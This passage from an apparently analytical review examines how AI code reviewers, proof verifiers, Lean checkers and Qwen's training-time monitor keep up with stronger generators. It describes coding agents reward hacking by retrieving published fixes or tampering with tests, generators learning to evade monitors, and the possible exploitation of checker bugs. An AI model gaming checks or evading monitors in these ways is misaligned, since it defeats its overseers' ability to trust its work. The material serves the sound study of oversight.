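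To test the argument about tokens, Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex different token budgets to find bugs that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the coder had used, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But its recall, the share of known bugs it found, was consistently higher on human-written code and fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank. The reviewer's advantage is therefore smaller on the code that most needs checking, which fits the evidence that stronger generators make subtler mistakes.

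OpenAI also looked at what developers did with the comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" and that oversight was not meaningfully weakening. They acknowledged that they had no clean direct measurement and that the two groups of pull requests differ.

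### Whether these figures could reveal a shared blind spot

The 46% and 53% figures can't show whether the reviewer shares the coder's blind spots, because they count only comments, and the reviewer doesn't comment on bugs it misses. Suppose Codex writes 1,000 pull requests and the reviewer posts one comment on each of 360 of them. About 166 of the comments lead to a change. The other 640 pull requests might contain 20 serious bugs that Codex can't recognise, or 200, and the figures would be the same. The 36% comment rate can't settle the question either, because it would fall if the reviewer missed more bugs or if the coder made fewer.

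The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or people may treat code differently when they didn't write it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

An edit is also only indirect evidence that a comment was right. Some authors make a harmless change just to settle the matter, and others ignore a correct warning. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz described dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after an hour's work that Codex had been right.

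Public data has the same limitation. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that Codex left an average of 0.89 comments on pull requests written by Codex and 0.91 on those written by other AI products. The averages are similar, but they point out that such data can't show whether author and reviewer share failures unless we also know which bugs the code contained.

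OpenAI's recall test uses known bugs, but only ones that an earlier model had found, so it can't reveal the kinds of bugs that both models miss. If a codebase has 100 serious bugs, and the earlier model found 60 of them and the new model finds 54 of those 60, measured recall is 90%. True recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 40 bugs the new model finds.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, give some idea of how large this bias can be. They collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. People had caught half of them in review, before the change was merged, and the other half only later. GPT-5.6 Sol's top five comments included 65.6% of the bugs caught in review, but only 49.0% of those caught later. All ten models they tested showed a similar gap. Some of it may arise because it is difficult to trace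 a later bug to the change that caused it, but testing a reviewer on bugs that other reviewers caught probably makes it look better than it is.

### Independent tests in 2026

The same benchmark supports part of OpenAI's argument. Averaged over both groups of bugs, GPT-5.4 found 53.6%, GPT-5.5 found 55.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3%. The best Claude score rose much faster, from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. These scores show that reviewers are improving, but not that they are keeping up with the mistakes of newer coders, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of bugs from changes dating back to 2015.

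Scores also dropped sharply on private company repositories, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. Written rules can supply some of that knowledge, but someone has to know about a problem before they can write a rule for it. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that the reviewer found 58.3% of the required project-specific problems without such rules and 98% with them.

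A reviewer built on the same model as the coder can catch the coder's mistakes. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave GPT-5.5, running in Codex, 116 programming problems, and 71.6% of its solutions passed hidden tests. After GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts without running them, 84.5% passed. It fixed 21 wrong solutions and broke 6 correct ones. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate to 89.7%, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, so the extra gain may not come from using a different model. The same uncertainty applies to the results in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?* One review by Claude and one by another company's model found more planted errors in Claude's work than two reviews by Claude did, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4.

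Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts, 91.4% of which were already correct. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checked its work more thoroughly than GPT-5.5 while writing, since it took more than twice as long. If so, a same-model reviewer will add less as coders get better at checking their work before submitting it. The remaining mistakes will be the ones the model tends to miss.

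*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested reviewers on mistakes of this kind. Ten models worked through chains of 20 coding requests based on the histories of real projects, and hidden tests from the original developers determined whether each result was correct. From each model, the study took 109 wrong implementations submitted as finished and paired each with a correct one by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told who had written them. The reviewing score in the table is the percentage of wrong code rejected plus the percentage of correct code accepted, minus 100, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100.

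| Model | Chains completed correctly | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Reviewing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 55% | 42% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 42% | 57% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 40% | 58% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 95% | 2% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 89% | 3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 8% | 15 |

In the Claude models, coding and reviewing improved together, though from a very low base. The newer OpenAI models were better coders than GPT-5.6 Sol but no better at telling right code from wrong, and they rejected more of both. The OpenAI result is evidence against assuming that coding and reviewing improve together whenever the same model does both.

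The OpenAI models were also much more lenient towards their own code. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. They were more lenient towards their own correct code as well, rejecting 14–34% of it, compared with 45–61% of other models', so a shared blind spot for errors may not fully explain the difference. They may be more lenient because a model interprets a request the same way when it writes code and when it reviews it, so its own solutions look right whether or not they are. Reviewers ran their own tests in nearly all cases, but this didn't solve the problem, possibly because a test can be based on the same misreading as the code.

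These results are much worse than those from the bug-finding benchmark, partly because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted how many known bugs appeared among a reviewer's comments, with no penalty for false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta asked for a verdict on code that had already passed its author's checks. They also used general-purpose agents, so OpenAI's dedicated reviewer might do better.

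How much a shared weakness matters depends on who else reviews the code. OpenAI recommends using Codex alongside human reviewers, not in place of them, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest.

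Even a simple outside label can help. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the coding agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. The average share of chains completed correctly rose from 51% to 59%.

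## Checking mathematical proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2 and formal proof checkers

A reviewer can test a program by running it, but has to read a mathematical proof to check it. Developers have automated this checking in two ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find flaws in proofs written in ordinary language, and had to retrain it as the model writing the proofs improved. Other developers have their models write proofs in a formal language, which a program with fixed rules can check. That program mostly doesn't need to improve along with the models, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement it checked is the intended one.

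### Training a model to find flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, both writes proofs and checks them. Shao and colleagues wanted to replace rewards based on an answer key, because a model can get the right answer from a bad argument and many problems require a proof rather than a final answer. Models trained on answer keys also tended to call proofs valid even when the proofs contained obvious errors.

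The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then learned to match these scores by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the experts'. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

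Under this reward, the verifier earns full marks for scoring a proof 0 whenever the experts did too, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The team therefore used expert-graded analyses to train a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's written analysis and judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing flaws lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

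The rise in quality is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score. Some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better. Expert grades for the new analyses would have been a better test.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

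When the team asked a generator to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore gave the generator a reward with two parts:

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the reward for the self-assessment, is the product of two terms: the meta-verifier's score for the assessment, and 1 minus the difference between the generator's own score and the verifier's. The table gives the highest reward available in each case.

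| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't solve a problem earns more reward by admitting it, and one that finds a flaw in its proof earns the most by fixing it before answering. But the reward encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can detect. If the verifier wrongly gives a proof a score of 1, the generator earns the full reward for calling the proof correct and loses about a quarter of it for pointing out the fatal flaw.

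The generator and verifier also share more than a base model. In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights, so the generator begins with any blind spots the verifier has. The next verifier started from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs with subtler errors. Experts supplied them at first, with the verifier's analyses as a guide. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

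1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, it receives 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

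A majority vote would fail on an error that most analyses miss, but here a few confirmed objections are enough to catch it. Suppose each analysis has a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw. If 64 analyses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8^64, or less than one in a million. But if 5% of flawed proofs contain only flaws that the verifier can never detect, running more analyses can't reduce the share it misses below 5%.

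| Analyses | Missed if each has a 0.2 chance | Missed if 5% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 0.00006% | 5.0% |

Repeated checking also produces more false alarms, which is why the meta-verifier matters. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 2% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 64 analyses will produce at least one false report for 73% of correct proofs. If the meta-verifier dismisses 95% of these false reports, only about 6% of correct proofs will still have one.

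A flaw that no analysis finds does more damage in automatic labelling than in ordinary use, because the proof gets the label 1 and the next verifier learns from that label to accept such proofs. Shao and colleagues compared the automatic labels with experts' judgments and report that the two agreed well, but give no figure.

Runs of the same model do sometimes disagree in a useful way. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a 2026 paper, describes an agent built on GPT-5.4 that checked one flawed research-level proof ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times and once passed the bad step without checking it properly. Repeated checks would be very effective at catching that flaw, but one proof isn't enough to estimate how many flaws every run would miss.

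### The competition results and who graded them

| Test | Result | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Beat Google's gold-medal model on the easier half | DeepSeek's experts |
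| 91 in-house problems | Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 | Proofs improved with repeated self-correction | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The last two results are the weakest. DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with this family of verifiers and its rivals were not, so the comparison on the in-house problems favours DeepSeek. Some of the improvement on the shortlist could also reflect higher verifier scores without better proofs.

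The first three results rely on outside labels. For these competitions, the final model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. The mathematicians graded only the highest-scoring proofs. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier was still useful after the last round of training, though it covers only 24 problems.

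### Expert audits of accepted proofs

Open problems require a more accurate verifier than competition problems do, because few of the attempted proofs are correct. If 200 of 1,000 attempts were correct, a verifier that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 240 proofs, of which 40 (17%) would be wrong. If only 20 were correct, it would accept 69, of which 49 (71%) would be wrong.

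The best audit so far found a verifier doing much better than that. *QED* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that worked on 18 research projects. A verifier running on GPT-5.5 judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. If most of the rejected candidates were wrong, a verifier that let through 5% of wrong proofs would have accepted about ten wrong ones. The sample is small, and many candidates were attempts at the same problem. The audit also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected, or how well it would judge proofs from a generator trained on its verdicts.

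People still make the final judgment in most such projects. *Bolzano* (2026) reports 3,800 automated attempts on open problems, with a verifier's feedback guiding the search, and says the results still need human assessment. That assessment is slow, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions a benchmark of written proofs in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. Experts can also disagree. On a set of research problems called First Proof, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had six solutions "accepted by a majority of assessors", according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which suggests that some verdicts were not unanimous.

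Later projects have looked for labels that take less work to produce and don't come from the verifier alone. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains on proofs from many generators and problem sources, with labels that models help to produce and people audit. This variety should make the verifier less likely to learn only one generator's mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from Lean, a formal proof checker. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language. If Lean rejects a step because of a mathematical error, the ordinary-language version is labelled "wrong". The method produced 10,634 labelled proofs, and the verifier trained on them reads only ordinary language.

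### What a formal checker certifies

In Lean, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program called the kernel to check every step. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from Lean's axioms.

The kernel doesn't need to become more intelligent as generators do, because it doesn't have to find or understand the proof. The generator has to supply every step, and the kernel checks each one by the same rules, whether the proof is a student's exercise or one that no human could have found. If the generator overlooks a case, the proof has a gap and the kernel rejects it, however convincing the rest is. The Qwen Team's claim that generators outgrow every fixed reward is therefore hard to apply to the rules of logic.

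The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show how useful this is when generators get far ahead of human readers. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n×n matrix in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs on the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives lower bounds of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) steps for Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI's, where Ω hides a constant factor. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial nᶜ, because nᶜ equals exp(c · log n) and both exponents grow faster than log n.

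Anthropic's 70-page paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's came with about 440,000, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). No mathematician had yet gone through the proofs when they came out, which would have left the result of an ordinary paper in doubt for months. Aaronson considers the Lean certificates much stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally demand.

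A fixed checker can also catch what human experts miss. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 needed more substantial attention. The most serious was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument to avoid the problem.

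Checkers do need more capacity as proofs get longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, says that one project has passed 50 million lines and that independent checkers can't yet handle proofs of that size.

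Some problems don't need a formal proof, because a program can check the answer directly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to false theorems, and a small fixed program checked each one. One of the researchers examined 101 accepted counterexamples and found 99 valid, with no sign of reward hacking. But *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, which no such program can check.

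### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous. Suppose someone required a, b and c to be positive and no larger than n. The statement would then be true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the statement would cover almost none of the cases in Fermat's Last Theorem.

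Gaps between a paper's theorem and its formal version are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena Project found that for around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, so assuming it did would be the reader's error.

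Even an honest and complete statement can take a long time to check. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family. Xena Project reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable evidence, since omitting a real group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because the theorem would still be true if one were.

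The risk is smaller if people settle the formal statement before the generator starts work. *FrontierMath Erdős* supplies a Lean statement for each open conjecture, so the generator can't make the problem easier by changing the statement. When a model writes the statement as well as the proof, someone has to compare the statement with the original problem. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), AI agents do this. One translates the Lean code back into ordinary language, others look for differences, and a judge decides which differences matter. This makes the comparison faster, but the one thing Lean can't check again depends on a trained verifier that may have blind spots.

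Even a correct formal statement doesn't certify the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a written proof that wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of a true theorem, although the written proof was still wrong.

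They found milder differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. They don't say that the written proof is wrong. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger bound, which Lean never checked. Silent corrections would also be a problem for a method like *LeanPRM*, which would label a wrong written step "correct" if it were paired with a correct formal one.

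### Which axioms the proof uses

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, even the theorem they want to prove, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof. Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem on request, so anyone who checks can easily detect this trick. Extra axioms and altered statements are the standard objections to dubious proofs in the Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean users discuss their work.

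A tool called Comparator automates both checks. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a file with the intended theorem and a list of permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones. Comparator then checks the submitted proof against them.

The documented failures with axioms are mostly harmless. In *The Footprint Moved*, the small website Artificial Wasteland audited 26 of its own Lean files. Eight theorems used the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, but the site's pages had left it out. This was partly because a new release of Lean had changed a library proof, so the same file now relied on one more axiom. A bigger problem was that thirteen claims on the site went beyond what the files proved.

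### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean wrongly accepted. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that people use to catch such errors. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and an outdated version of nanoda accepted the faulty expression hidden there. Another user reduced the method to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

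Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past the main kernel. De Moura gave some examples two days later. OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every new bug the system found. Those were deliberate tests, but they show that a second checker helps when its bugs differ from the first's. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

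An invalid proof can also appear to pass even when the kernel has no fault. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in how Lean handled text that made a nonsensical proof look as though it had been checked.

Stronger generators threaten a fixed checker because they are also better at finding its bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a spike in discoveries of Lean bugs in 2026, after very few in earlier years. He has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Training could still encourage this, since a generator rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for writing a real proof.

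Unlike a trained verifier, though, a checker has a job defined precisely enough that someone can prove the checker does it. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Bugs in the compiler and other software that con-leche relies on could still cause errors. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. A false proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each version to pass both.

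## Qwen's coding agents and the monitor revised during training

A proof checker can stay fixed because the rules of logic don't change, but most coding work has no such rules to check against. In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that every verifier is a proxy for what the user wanted, and that training widens the gap between the two. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers during training.

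The team judge verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable verifier can practically score every attempt in a large training run. A faithful one gives verdicts that match what the user wanted, and a robust one stays faithful when a stronger generator trains against it. The team say that most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Expert review of every attempt, for example, would be faithful and robust but far too slow. A formal proof checker nearly meets all three, but few users write the formal specification it needs.

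### Tests as a reward

In the main experiment, agents try to fix problems in real software projects. Each agent gets a copy of a project and a description of a problem, usually one the project's developers have since solved. It earns the reward if its changes pass a set of tests.

Some of these tests are unfaithful before any training starts. One task's whole description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required two operators. Another task's tests required an output message containing a typo. In a third task, the bug was that the package failed to load without an optional component, but the tests covered unrelated physics calculations, so fixing the bug did not change whether they passed.

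The team therefore built an agent to screen tasks before training. The agent can run commands inside the project and see a reference solution. It rates how clear the task description is and judges whether the tests cover what the description specifies, more than that, or less.

Screening doesn't stop an agent from passing good tests by taking a shortcut. Because the problems are real and already solved, the solution is often online or in the project's own records. The team hardened the environment against known leaks of this kind, then checked the agent's runs for seven types of shortcut. Most no longer helped the agent pass. Runs passed less often than average when the agent searched the project's history, tampered with the tests or the way they ran, tailored its code to the visible tests, or reasoned about how the grader worked.

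Runs in which the agent retrieved the published solution still passed more often. They made up only 4.32% of runs, but 72.34% of them passed, compared with 59.99% of all runs. Runs that searched online for discussion of the fix were also slightly more likely to pass. These are correlations, and agents may look for the answer mainly when a task is hard, in which case the true advantage of retrieval would be larger than 12 points.

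Retrieval is so rare that it accounts for only about 5% of the passes, but training can make it more common because it has a higher success rate. If developers trained the generator to imitate the passing runs after each round, and the success rates stayed the same, retrieval would grow from 4.3% of runs to about 24% after ten rounds.

A copied solution fits the usual definition of a verifier's error poorly, because the code is correct and should pass the tests. But the training was supposed to teach the agent to fix bugs, and an agent that has learned to look up fixes will be no use on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

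### How the monitor works

The team responded with a monitor that examines how the agent reached its answer. For every run, the system records the agent's commands, its network access, the files it opened and edited, and its final changes. The monitor compares this record with a list of risky patterns. Each entry describes the evidence to look for, the information that could leak, and what to do about it. When a run matches a pattern, the training algorithm penalises the tokens involved, which reduces the reward for taking the shortcut.

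The team revised the list throughout training in a repeating cycle:

1. After each stretch of training, they sampled runs from the current generator, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. A reviewing agent read these runs and looked for new shortcuts.
3. The team added any shortcut that kept recurring to the list.
4. The updated monitor went into the next stretch of training.

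Prioritising passing runs is sensible because they will include any successful shortcut that the monitor has missed. But the reviewing agent still has to recognise the shortcut, which goes on the list only if it recurs, and by then the generator has already earned some reward for it.

In a discussion of the paper on the website Hugging Face, a reply apparently from one of its authors describes reward hacking as "information about where the proxy and the intent diverge". Each exploit reveals a requirement that nobody had thought to write down, but only once someone notices the exploit.

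### What the results measure

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. They call a passing run "hacked" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. With the monitor, hacked passes fell on average from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The last column of the table is the sum of the two.

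| Benchmark | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | Clean passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

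The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points with monitoring, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the unmonitored model. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes dropped sharply in the later stages, which is overoptimisation that the tests alone would not have revealed.

The simplest reading of the 20-point rise in clean passes is that the monitor made the model try to solve problems itself more often, but had much less effect on how well it solved them. A hacked pass counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. About 62% of the unmonitored model's runs did not trigger the monitor, and roughly 65% of those passed. Nearly all of the monitored model's runs avoided triggering it, and 61% of those passed. The tasks in these two groups may differ in difficulty.

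The larger problem is that "clean" only means the monitor didn't flag the solution, and the generator had been trained to avoid being flagged. Suppose two models each pass 61 of 100 tasks, and the monitor flags one of each model's passes. If the first model solved its remaining 60 tasks honestly, and the second solved 45 honestly and used an unknown shortcut for 15, both would have a clean score of 60%.

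The fall in the total pass rate is some evidence that the generator did not replace every blocked shortcut with an equally effective hidden one. If it had, it would presumably still pass about 69% of tasks. But it could have replaced some of them.

### Measuring what the monitor misses

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because training changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for code generation, describes this feedback loop and tracks how well monitors detect that behaviour as the generator changes.

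A second model used as a judge may not be independent enough either. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model on coding tasks with a deliberate loophole, so they could label every hack exactly. Several model judges performed about equally well in a test before training but very differently during it. When the generator learned to evade one judge, three others that were not used in its training lost roughly three-quarters as much accuracy as that judge did. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the generator can't learn a pattern from random mistakes.

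Their judges saw only the model's output, while Qwen's monitor sees a record of the agent's actions. An agent can write a misleading explanation more easily than it can hide a network request from the system that logs it. Qwen's monitor may therefore be harder to fool, although an agent could still reach the answer by a method nobody has listed as risky.

Outside labels would provide better evidence, but the right kind depends on the shortcut. If an agent has tailored its code to the tests it can see, new tests may expose it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests that check features one at a time, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. A much higher pass rate on the visible tests suggests that the agent tailored its code to them. Extra tests don't always add much, though. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared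 hidden tests, model judges and a check for edited test files with one another and with human review. The model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous hacks, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Even thorough tests can't identify a copied solution, because the copied code is correct. The most direct check is to remove the agent's access to the answer and see whether its score falls. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran such a check. An auditing agent found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access.

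Running both versions of Qwen-Turbo in a sealed environment would be a good test of the monitor. If the monitored model reached 60.53% without cheating, its score should barely change, while the unmonitored model's should fall sharply. Some drop would be expected even without cheating, since agents also use the internet to read documentation and install packages.

Comparing an agent's scores on unrelated benchmarks can also reveal a leak. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. No other benchmark showed the gain, and the cause was project history that the company had failed to remove. Qwen's three benchmarks are less useful for this kind of comparison because they all consist of real problems with published solutions.

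Developers could estimate the monitor's catch rate directly by using tasks with planted shortcuts that record when they are used. Efroni (2026) built such tasks for *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. These tasks measure how often a monitor misses planted shortcuts, but not whether it would catch one that nobody has thought of. To find those, people would have to read a random sample of clean passes. If they read 300 and found no hacks, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of clean passes involved a shortcut that a careful reader would recognise.

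### Whether the monitor had to change

The experiment compared a run without a monitor to one with a monitor that the team kept revising. It shows that monitoring helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the revisions. A third run that kept the first version of the list throughout would have tested the paper's main claim much more directly.

The team's own history gives the claim some support. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, published in March 2026, describes how the team removed known leaks from their training tasks, but new forms of reward hacking emerged later in training. They then added a fixed rule to block certain attempts to reach the original project online. After reading a selection of runs, they reported that hacking was "effectively eliminated". Three months later, *The Verification Horizon* described shortcuts that still worked in a hardened environment and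 a list that needed constant additions. The two papers involve different models, so this doesn't prove that the March rule failed, but it suggests that finding no hacking at one point in training is weak evidence that there will be none later.

The claim that no fixed reward lasts is still too broad. Formal proof checkers are a counterexample, and a fixed rule can also work permanently if it makes a way of cheating impossible. For example, an agent with no route to the published solution can't retrieve it, however capable it becomes. Developers can rarely rely on this, because agents need network access for legitimate work and a more capable agent may find routes the developers overlooked.

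### Judging web pages

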